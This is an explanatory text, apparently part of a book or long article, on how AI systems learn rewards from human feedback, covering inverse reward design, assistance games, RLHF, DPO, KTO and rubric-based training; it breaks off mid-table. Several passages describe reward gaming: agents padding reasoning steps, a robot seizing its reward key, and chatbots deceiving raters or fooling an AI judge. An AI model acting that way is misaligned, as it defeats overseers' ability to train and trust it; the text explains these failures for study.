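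In one experiment, an agent lived in a small grid with two boxes it could open. Its fitness depended only on how often it ate. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life and contained food in the second half. An agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from until the food appeared. The best reward the search found also encouraged opening boxes. Agents with this reward practised on the empty boxes, so they were ready when the food arrived and ate more over their lives.

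The extra reward helped mainly because the agent's life was short. With enough time, the agent would have learned to open the boxes without it. The result also depended on trying many rewards on many simulated lives, which a person training a single robot cannot do. She would have to guess which extra reward will help, and a bad guess could teach the robot to collect that reward instead of doing its task, as happened with the circling bicycle.

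### Rewarding the steps of a language model's reasoning

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can work through a mathematics problem by writing down each step. If the problem has a known answer, the designer can state the objective exactly, as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. With only that score, it is hard to tell which of 50 steps went wrong. A process reward model gives more detailed feedback by scoring every step.

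Adding up the step scores brings back the bicycle's problem, since a model can raise its total by writing more steps that look good. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that training on this sum collapsed almost immediately. They replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so a model gains nothing by padding. Models trained this way matched the reasoning performance of models trained on final answers, with about 30% as many training steps. The researchers got their best model by also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

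Another approach rewards progress, as the shaping theorem would suggest. In *Rewarding Progress* (2025), Setlur and colleagues scored each step by how much it changed the probability of reaching a correct answer. This score is a difference in potentials, with the chance of success as the potential. A true but useless remark scores zero, and a mistake gets a negative score equal to the drop in the chance of success. The researchers estimated that chance by having a second model, called a prover, finish the solution. Compared with using a reward model that scored only the final answer, training with these step scores needed five to six times fewer samples and improved accuracy by more than 6%.

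The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because the probabilities are estimates and the model may learn to write steps whose estimates are too high. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave this as one reason for not using process reward models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. They rewarded correct final answers and a required format instead, and the model still learned to reason at length. Rewarding final answers works only if some of the model's attempts succeed. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the answers earn 0, and only feedback on the steps can show which attempts came closer.

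## How can feedback serve as evidence about an objective nobody has written down?

An agent that treats praise as evidence can use it to judge whether the trainer in the corridor wants the robot beside her or is testing its wheels. Advise agents reason similarly about whether an action is right, but an agent that reasons about objectives can also work out what to do in places where it has received no feedback.

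### What two praises can show

Suppose the robot takes the side door, comes out next to the trainer and hears "good". Beforehand, it considered the two objectives equally likely. It assumes that she would praise this trip with probability 0.9 if she wants it beside her. If she wants to test its wheels, the probability is 0.3, since she might be pleased to see it anyway. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants it beside her is now

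(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If she praises a second trip through the door, the same calculation raises the probability of the first objective from 0.75 to 0.9. Each praise triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. Silence would favor the second objective, because its probability is 0.1 under the first objective and 0.7 under the second. One silence after the two praises would lower the probability of the first objective to 0.56.

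Now suppose the trainer praises everything out of politeness. The robot hears the same two praises and again arrives at 0.9. The correct probability is still 0.5, because she would have praised the robot whichever objective she had. After five praises, the robot's probability is 0.996. More praise cannot correct this mistake, which lies in the robot's assumptions about when she gives praise.

The robot can partly protect itself by allowing that the trainer may just be polite. If it starts with a 20% probability that she praises everything, two praises raise its confidence only to 76%. Its confidence peaks at about 78% and then falls to 71% by the tenth praise in a row, because a trainer who meant her praise would probably have stayed silent at least once by then.

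### A written reward is evidence too

Designers also reveal what they want when they write a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying on dirt paths and off the grass. She gives each type of ground a score and checks that the robot behaves well on a map of grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, so nothing in her reward discourages the robot from driving through it.

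Inverse reward design reasons backwards from the reward Alice wrote to the rewards she might have meant. It assumes that

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

Here w\* is the list of true scores, w̃ is the list that Alice wrote, and M̃ is the training map. ξ is the path the robot takes on that map when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) counts the squares of each type along it, so the expression in square brackets is the true score the path earns on average. The number β sets how good the robot assumes Alice is at choosing rewards. She is more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour on the training map. The robot combines this with its prior, the probabilities it had already given to the possible true rewards.

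The training map has no lava, so the path is worth the same whether the true score for lava is −10, 0 or +10. The robot learns something about grass from Alice's choice, but its probabilities for lava don't change.

Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose every step earns a reward of −1, and the robot can choose between a direct route of five steps, one of them onto lava, and a detour of nine steps.

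| True score for lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | +5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |

If the three scores are equally likely, a robot that maximises the average score crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route whose lowest possible score is highest, which is the detour.

They tested this on simulated maps, with no lava in the training maps and lava on 5% of the squares in the test maps. The cautious robot substantially outperformed one that took the reward literally. It also coped when two sensors that had always agreed during training disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

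In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and had no category for lava. It still avoided lava when the reward was calculated directly from those numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because Alice's reward now depended on the labels instead of being a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

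Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so they expect that it will need to ask the designer questions. The prior also matters, because the robot cannot infer a reward that it has no way to represent. If it described ground only by its colour values, perhaps no combination of scores for those values would amount to "avoid lava". Alice was also simulated, and real designers may make more systematic mistakes.

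A designer can supply more evidence by writing several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the robot treats all of them as observations of one true reward. This made the designers' work easier and improved the robot's performance.

### When only the human knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models the inference as a two-player game with a human and a robot. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, each player's action and θ, a description of the goal. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to infer it from her actions, and she can choose actions that make this easier. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

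Stuart Russell, a co-author of this work and of inverse reward design, argues that a reward signal is information about the true reward, not the true reward itself. If the trainer's key presses were the reward, the robot would gain by seizing the key and holding it down. In an assistance game, a key press is useful only as evidence about θ, and the robot learns nothing about θ by pressing the key itself.

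The corridor example shows what the robot would lose by taking over the key. Suppose it must choose between the door and the corridor, and the trainer wants only one of them. If it guesses, it is right half the time. If it first makes one trip through the door and waits for an honest response, it will be right 75% of the time after praise and 87.5% of the time after silence, or 80% overall. If it took over the key, it would lose that evidence and be right only half the time.

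In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) make the same point about deception. A chatbot trained on people's ratings can earn reward by deceiving the raters, whereas an assistant in one of these games earns it only if the person's goal is met.

Russell's argument depends on the robot's prior and on its model of the trainer. If the prior gives the true goal a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. If the model doesn't account for politeness, the robot soon becomes almost certain about the goal and has little reason to keep learning from feedback. It might then pursue the wrong goal even if it has no incentive to seize the key. And if the model doesn't distinguish the trainer's presses from the robot's own, the argument fails, because the robot will treat its own presses as evidence of what the trainer wants.

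### One formula for praise, pushes and the off switch

People reveal what they want in many ways besides praise. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of them as a choice from a set of options. If r is the true reward, the probability that a person chooses option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ she had. The function ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward applies to what the robot does and not to a word or a push. A higher β means that she chooses the best option more reliably. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from her choice to r.

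| What the person does | What she could have done instead | Behaviours the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Praises or punishes | Given the opposite response | What it did and what she expected |
| Demonstrates a path | Demonstrated any other path | Her path and all the others |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it another way | The paths that each push would lead to |
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | Stopping now and finishing its plan |
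| Gives an instruction | Given a different one | The paths that fit each instruction |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug. It thinks crossing is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2 to its owner, while stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, she would switch it off 88% of the time if crossing is worth −2 and 12% of the time if it is worth +2. If she switches it off, the probability that crossing is bad rises from 50% to 88%. With β = 0.1, it rises only to 55%, because the robot expects her to use the switch almost at random.

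The entry for praise reflects the finding that people judge a learner against their own expectations. The robot therefore also has to guess what the person expected.

Physical corrections need more translation. Imagine a robot arm that carries a cup high above a table until its owner pushes it down. Most earlier work on such corrections changed the arm's path but not its objective, so the arm might carry the next cup just as high. Jeon and colleagues describe a method by Andrea Bajcsy and others in which the push also counts as evidence. The push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot bends the rest of its planned path smoothly to pass through the new position:

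ψ(push) = planned path + A⁻¹ × push

The matrix A determines how far the change spreads to earlier and later moments. The robot compares the bent path with the paths other pushes would have produced. A low path is a good choice if the owner wants the cup close to the table, so the robot assigns that objective a higher probability. The push gives no information about the cup's destination, because all the bent paths end in the same place.

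Because the same formula applies to every type of feedback, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also calculate which type would be most informative. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the most useful at first, and comparisons between two paths became more useful once the robot had a rough idea of the reward.

The robot usually has to guess what options the person had. If the owner could only push the arm down from where she stood, her push is weaker evidence of what she wants than it looks. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

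### Teaching in ordinary words

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied what people write when they give feedback in their own words. They paired 208 online workers as teachers and learners. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could send typed messages.

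Teachers praised or criticized what the learner had done, with comments such as "good job", in 63% of rounds. They gave descriptions, such as saying that yellow is bad, in 34% of rounds, and said what the learner should have done in 6%. They tended to begin with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

Sumers and colleagues then built learners that turn each message into a number for how positive it is and a list of the features it refers to. "Good job" refers to everything the learner has just collected, while "yellow is bad" refers only to yellow. The learner looks for feature values w that explain the messages:

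positivity of the message = f · w + random error

where f lists the features. A "literal" version used only what the message stated. A "pragmatic" version also assumed that a teacher who just writes "pink circles" means that pink circles are good, and that features the teacher leaves out matter less. A third learner was a neural network trained on the messages from the human pairs.

The researchers paired these learners with 148 new teachers. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten rounds.

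| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 |
| Human (from the first experiment) | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner came close to the human score, although the comparison is not exact. The humans could see their scores after each round, which gave them extra information about the values, but they also had to steer by hand.

The pragmatic learner outperformed the literal one because of two simple assumptions about how people talk. When Sumers and colleagues gave it one type of message at a time, drawn from many teachers, it scored higher with descriptions (58.2) than with praise and criticism (50.4). "Good job" leaves the learner to work out which of several objects was good, but a description can name the feature that made an object good.

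### When the agent has the wrong idea of the person

The formula in reward-rational choice assumes that people choose better options more often but make occasional mistakes, which is called Boltzmann rationality. Real people are also short-sighted, overconfident and misinformed, so it matters how much the assumption distorts the inferred rewards. Most research on this question studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from what people do, but it uses the same kind of model.

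Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a person's irrationality can make their reward harder or easier to infer, provided the robot knows what kind of irrationality it is. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who plans only four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because the other reward is too far away for them to consider. A robot that assumes they considered both concludes that the nearby reward cannot be worth much less than the other.

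Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors a model of human behavior can contain and still lead to a reward with the same best policies as the true one. A model that assumes people always act optimally works only if it contains no errors. The Boltzmann model works for anyone who chooses the best action most often, even if it is wrong about how their other choices are distributed. But neither model works with a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of how actions affect the world.

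A robot that assumes the wrong discount factor can misjudge someone's rewards. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 takes a reward of 6 now over 10 one step later, because the later reward is worth only 5 to them now. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the later reward is at most 6 / 0.9, or about 6.7. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give a similar set of best policies, but they did not analyse that case in this paper.

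*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that small errors in a robot's model of a person can, in the worst case, cause large errors in the reward it infers. For any task with continuous actions and any set of recorded behaviour, a hypothetical person can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still have a reward that the robot gets badly wrong. However, this person would have to deviate from the model in exactly the actions that the robot recorded, which seems unlikely in practice.

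Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The constant c comes from the assumption that, roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises does not become attractive again as that reward rises further. Many natural biases fit this assumption, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

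The researchers tested the idea on a spacecraft-landing game, using recordings of ten people who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As they made the robot's model of a player more like these people, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. This is good evidence, but only for a simple case in which the robot had to infer a single number.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue against measuring the error in an inferred reward by its numerical distance from the true one. Suppose the true rewards for two actions are 0.01 and 0, and the robot infers 0 and 0.01. The numbers are almost the same, but the robot will choose the wrong action every time. If it had inferred 100 and 0, it would choose correctly even though the numbers were far off. Using a measure based on how rewards rank policies,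 Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model of a person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The experiments by Hong and colleagues give reason to expect that better models of people will help, but they do not show that a nearly correct model is safe to act on.

### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the robot has to plan for every goal the human might have. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human knows the goal to make the calculation exponentially simpler. In their larger problems, the human chose actions that taught the robot, and the robot interpreted them as teaching. But studies of assistance games typically involved no more than about ten possible goals.

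Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. Both receive +1 for every correct change to a block and −1 for every incorrect one.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. One part of AssistanceZero's neural network predicts the plan, and another predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible future moves.

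The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Models that maximised the reward built much faster than people, while models that only imitated recorded players built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning gave the best results. Alone, this simulated person needed 245 block changes per house. With AssistanceZero it needed 179, and the assistant built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%.

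The researchers then had real people build the same house alone and with different helpers. On a scale of 1 to 5, the participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it would remove others. The study did not include an assistant trained on human ratings, because single moves in the game are hard to rate.

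Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would then have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear, and less reason to deceive the user, because the judge would know the task. But it could still gain by fooling the judge. Most requests to a chatbot come with nothing like the Minecraft plan, which the training program could use to check every block.

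## How are human judgements turned into training for language models?

In most chatbot conversations, only a reader can judge whether an answer was good, but a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements, and uses its predictions as the reward signal.

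### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI developed the method on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without giving it a score. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. Teaching the robot took 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time. Meanwhile the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the backflip it produced was much less elegant.

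Three processes ran side by side:

1. The robot acted, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. The software picked pairs of clips from the robot's behaviour and sent them to the person.
3. The reward model learned to predict all the choices the person had made so far.

Unlike a TAMER agent, this robot maximised the sum of predicted rewards, the objective that had led Knox and Stone's frogs into positive reward cycles. Comparisons remove one cause of those cycles, trainers' generous rewards. Someone who likes both clips still has to choose one or call it a tie. Adding 1 to the reward for every step of two equally long clips doesn't change which is better, so Christiano and colleagues could shift the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed the ends of episodes, because stopping an episode when the robot falls over reveals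 part of the task.

The researchers supplied the backflip feedback themselves, but in other tests most feedback came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. With 700 comparisons, agents on standard robotics tasks did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their feedback beat a standard algorithm that learned from the score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

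Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave scores. Even with a simulated judge that made no mistakes, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that their size was hard to predict. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952:

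P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If they are 1.2 and 0.4, the formula gives a 69% chance that a person prefers A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 also give 69%. This is the formula for reward-rational choice from the previous section, with two options and β = 1. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

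Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns a higher probability to the choices people made. If a person picks B in this example, training lowers A's score relative to B's. The change is larger than if the person had picked A, because the model had given B the lower probability. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people sometimes answer carelessly even when the comparison is obvious.

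### The pipeline for language models

OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, on a wide range of written requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 comparisons per prompt. A reward model learned from these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. Third, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers without any human judgement of them, and the algorithm PPO adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

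Each answer was a complete episode, which the reward model scored once. The language model therefore could not collect praise by going back and forth between good steps, as an agent can in the A-B-C corridor. It could still learn to write whatever kind of answer the reward model overrated.

In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

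Contractors who had produced none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had. The reward models also carried over fairly well to new contractors. They correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by others. Two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have.

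Ouyang and colleagues say that the model learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general. The contractors also had to guess what the writer of each prompt wanted. The researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same people could rank the same answers differently at the two stages.

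### The penalty for drifting

If PPO maximised the score alone, the model could drift into strange or ungrammatical text that happened to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of the first step, called the reference model. Training then increases the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

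This objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, we multiply the second answer's probability by exp(2), or about 7.4, to get 0.74, while the first stays at 0.9. Z(x) is the sum of these, so the second answer's new probability is 0.74 / (0.9 + 0.74), or 45%.

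| Penalty weight β | Probability of the second answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
| No penalty | 100% |

At 45%, both answers are worth about 0.25 after the penalty, so the model gains nothing by moving further in either direction. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of 0, whatever its score.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Ouyang and colleagues used it to limit over-optimisation, which means raising the score past the point where the answers stop improving.

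### Where the hint becomes the objective

RLHF uses two of the four readings of "good" from the first section, one after the other. While the reward model is being trained, each contractor's choice is evidence to be weighed against thousands of others, and it gives the language model no reward. PPO then trains the language model to maximize the reward model's scores, as it would points in Pong.

Christiano and colleagues described their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. But a standard reward model gives one score with no estimate of its uncertainty, whereas the cautious robot in *Inverse Reward Design* took many possible rewards into account. A score of 1 is probably reliable if the reward model was trained on a thousand similar answers, and may be little more than a guess if the kind of answer is unfamiliar,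 but PPO treats both scores alike. The drift penalty protects against this only indirectly, because it discourages answers that the reference model was unlikely to give, whether or not the reward model can score them accurately.

New comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes as the agent discovers them. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its rallies could go on forever. Ouyang and colleagues could also repeat the second and third steps with new rankings, but most of their comparisons used answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

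Treating the score as the objective also assumes that there is a stable quantity to estimate. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is the correct answer, so people's preferences have to be used instead. In reinforcement learning, the same answer is supposed to earn the same reward every time, but people's preferences drift, and can shift even while they are labelling a long series of examples. The reward model also reduces many considerations to one number. If one reader likes the rhymes in the first poem and another likes the castle in the second, their disagreement only moves the two scores closer together.

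### Removing the reward model

RLHF is complicated to run, because the language model has to keep writing new answers for a second model to score. Rafailov and colleagues found that they could leave out the second model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the exact solution above and rearranges it to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

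Z(x) is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

σ(β × log(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β × log(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. DPO adjusts the language model directly to make people's recorded choices more probable under this formula. That raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and the change is largest where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly.

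In the two-answer example, a score gap of 1 means people prefer the second answer 73% of the time. If DPO fits that percentage exactly with β = 0.5, the model gives the second answer 45% of the time, just as it did with a separate reward model and the same penalty weight.

DPO removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning and the need to generate answers during training. It keeps the comparisons, the reference model, the penalty weight and the assumption about how people choose. Although DPO has no separate step that maximises a fitted score, its training target is still the model that would maximise that score under the penalty. Mistakes in the comparisons can therefore still make the trained model worse.

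In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was at least as effective as RLHF with PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding simple conversations. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, a 2026 overview, calls DPO a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### Learning from "good" and "bad" alone

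A trainer who says "good" has judged one answer and may never see another for the same prompt to compare it with. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning from such feedback, in which each example is an answer labelled desirable or undesirable.

The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. KTO gives each example a value of the same kind, and training increases the average value:

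- desirable answer: λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))
- undesirable answer: λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Here r is log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's current answers, and λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. The difference r − z₀ has the same form as an advantage, since it compares one answer with the model's current average. If the model makes a praised answer more likely only through a crude change to all its answers, z₀ rises too and the model makes no progress, so it has to learn what was good about that particular answer.

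Repeated praise has less and less effect because σ levels off as it approaches 1. Updates also shrink when a label strongly contradicts what the model has learned. This protects the model from some mistaken labels, but it may also keep the model from learning something difficult.

The weights help when a trainer praises much more often than they correct. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the desirable examples together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the undesirable ones. If a trainer has given 900 praises and 100 corrections, each correction should therefore count six to nine times as much as each praise.

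KTO matched or beat DPO in tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one set of school mathematics problems, switching from DPO to KTO raised a model's score from 40.0 to 53.5. With a 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

These results are less direct evidence about praise than they seem, because the researchers made most of their labels by splitting comparisons. An answer labelled "desirable" was one that someone had preferred to another. Even when the researchers kept only one answer per prompt, its label came from a comparison. A person who sees a single answer has to supply her own standard, and the dog-training experiments showed that this standard can change as the learner improves.

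Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles disagreement between people better than DPO. They prove that DPO's best policy can favour the answer that only a minority prefers, as in the example above, where 73% of people prefer an answer that the model gives 45% of the time. For KTO, they prove that an update makes the majority's answer relatively more likely. But DPO does that too, and in the example it raised that answer from 10% to 45%. The drift penalty kept it from rising further, and RLHF with the same penalty would stop at 45% as well.

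### Checks, principles and rubrics

By 2026, developers had several ways to produce a training signal without asking a person about each answer. The simplest was to check answers automatically, as DeepSeek did with its model's final answers. A program can also run code to see whether it works. Such a reward is much closer to a point in Pong than to praise, but it is available only for tasks whose answers a rule can verify.

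For other tasks, a language model can act as the judge. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic began using for its Claude models in 2023, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and its critiques become part of the training signal. This needs less human labelling, but it makes the final model's behaviour depend on the quality of the principles. Anthropic published a new set in January 2026, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). Anthropic says in its announcement that Claude uses this document to produce training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's contractors made the same kind of judgements for InstructGPT.

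A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, with points for each. *AMARIS* (2026), which describes a system for improving rubrics during training, includes a sample rubric with +1 for acknowledging the user's premise, −2 for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful) and +3 for correctly refusing a harmful instruction. An answer that acknowledges the premise and then flatters the user would score 1 − 2 = −1. Unlike a reward model's single number, the points show which criterion lowered the score, so a designer can see what to change.

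Models increasingly both write rubrics and apply them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a new rubric for each research question. The model is rewarded when the report people preferred scores higher under its rubric. It is also rewarded for correct formatting and for the rubric's quality, as judged by another model, but only the first reward comes directly from human comparisons.

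In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the model being trained acts as the judge that applies the rubrics. Several leading models score each answer on every criterion, and the judge learns to reproduce their median score. Using the median removes a single model's mistake, but if most of the models share a mistake, the judge will learn it.

*Rubricon* (2026) tested automatically written rubrics on health questions. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 prompts, then graded its answers to another 500 with rubrics written by experts. They conclude that the automatic rubrics can provide a useful reward. The expert rubrics are a good independent standard, but the same Gemini model applied the rubrics in both training and the final test. If it overrated a certain style of answer, the trained model could have been rewarded for that style in training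 and scored higher for it in the test.

### Learning from people's reasons

A judge can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually train these models by rewarding the correct choice, but with only two options, a model can often guess correctly.

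In one example from Wang and colleagues, two answers try to comfort a friend who has lost his job. A reward model criticises the first for sounding too sombre and prefers the second for its upbeat energy. The human critic objects to the second because it brushes the friend's feelings aside. Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human ones and found flawed critiques in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a smaller specialised model's. These rates depend on the human critiques, since a model could make a sound point that the human critic had left out. They also used Gemini to make the comparisons, including those of its own critiques.

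The researchers then gave a reward model 1 point for the correct choice, plus a bonus if the main arguments in its critique matched the human's. A wrong choice earned nothing, whatever the critique. Two models trained this way did consistently better than the same models trained on the choice alone. A model can learn from the human critiques what mattered in an answer, much as Sumers and colleagues' learners learned more from "yellow is bad" than from "good job".

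Written critiques are expensive, so most datasets contain only the choices. Wang and colleagues used the examples that did have human critiques to train another model to predict how well a new critique would match a human one. They then used this model to supply the bonus for the rest of the data, and the results were comparable to those from using human critiques throughout.

### What people still judge

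Developers' documents only partly show how much human judgement goes into current models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among the model's training texts. Some of that data could be Claude's own rankings, so the entry doesn't show how many of the judgements came from people. The system card, which describes the model's training and testing, has a section on crowd workers, suggesting that Anthropic still pays people to contribute. People at Anthropic also wrote the constitution that Claude applies when it ranks responses, so their judgement affects comparisons they never see.

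## What can a language model learn from its users' praise and complaints?

Developers pay contractors to judge which answer to someone else's request is better. The user who wrote the request knows better than a contractor what she wanted, and her reaction often shows whether she got it. But she is trying to get something done, not to label training data, so the developer has to interpret her reaction.

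### The signals users leave

| Signal | What it can reveal | Who tends to give it |
|---|---|---|
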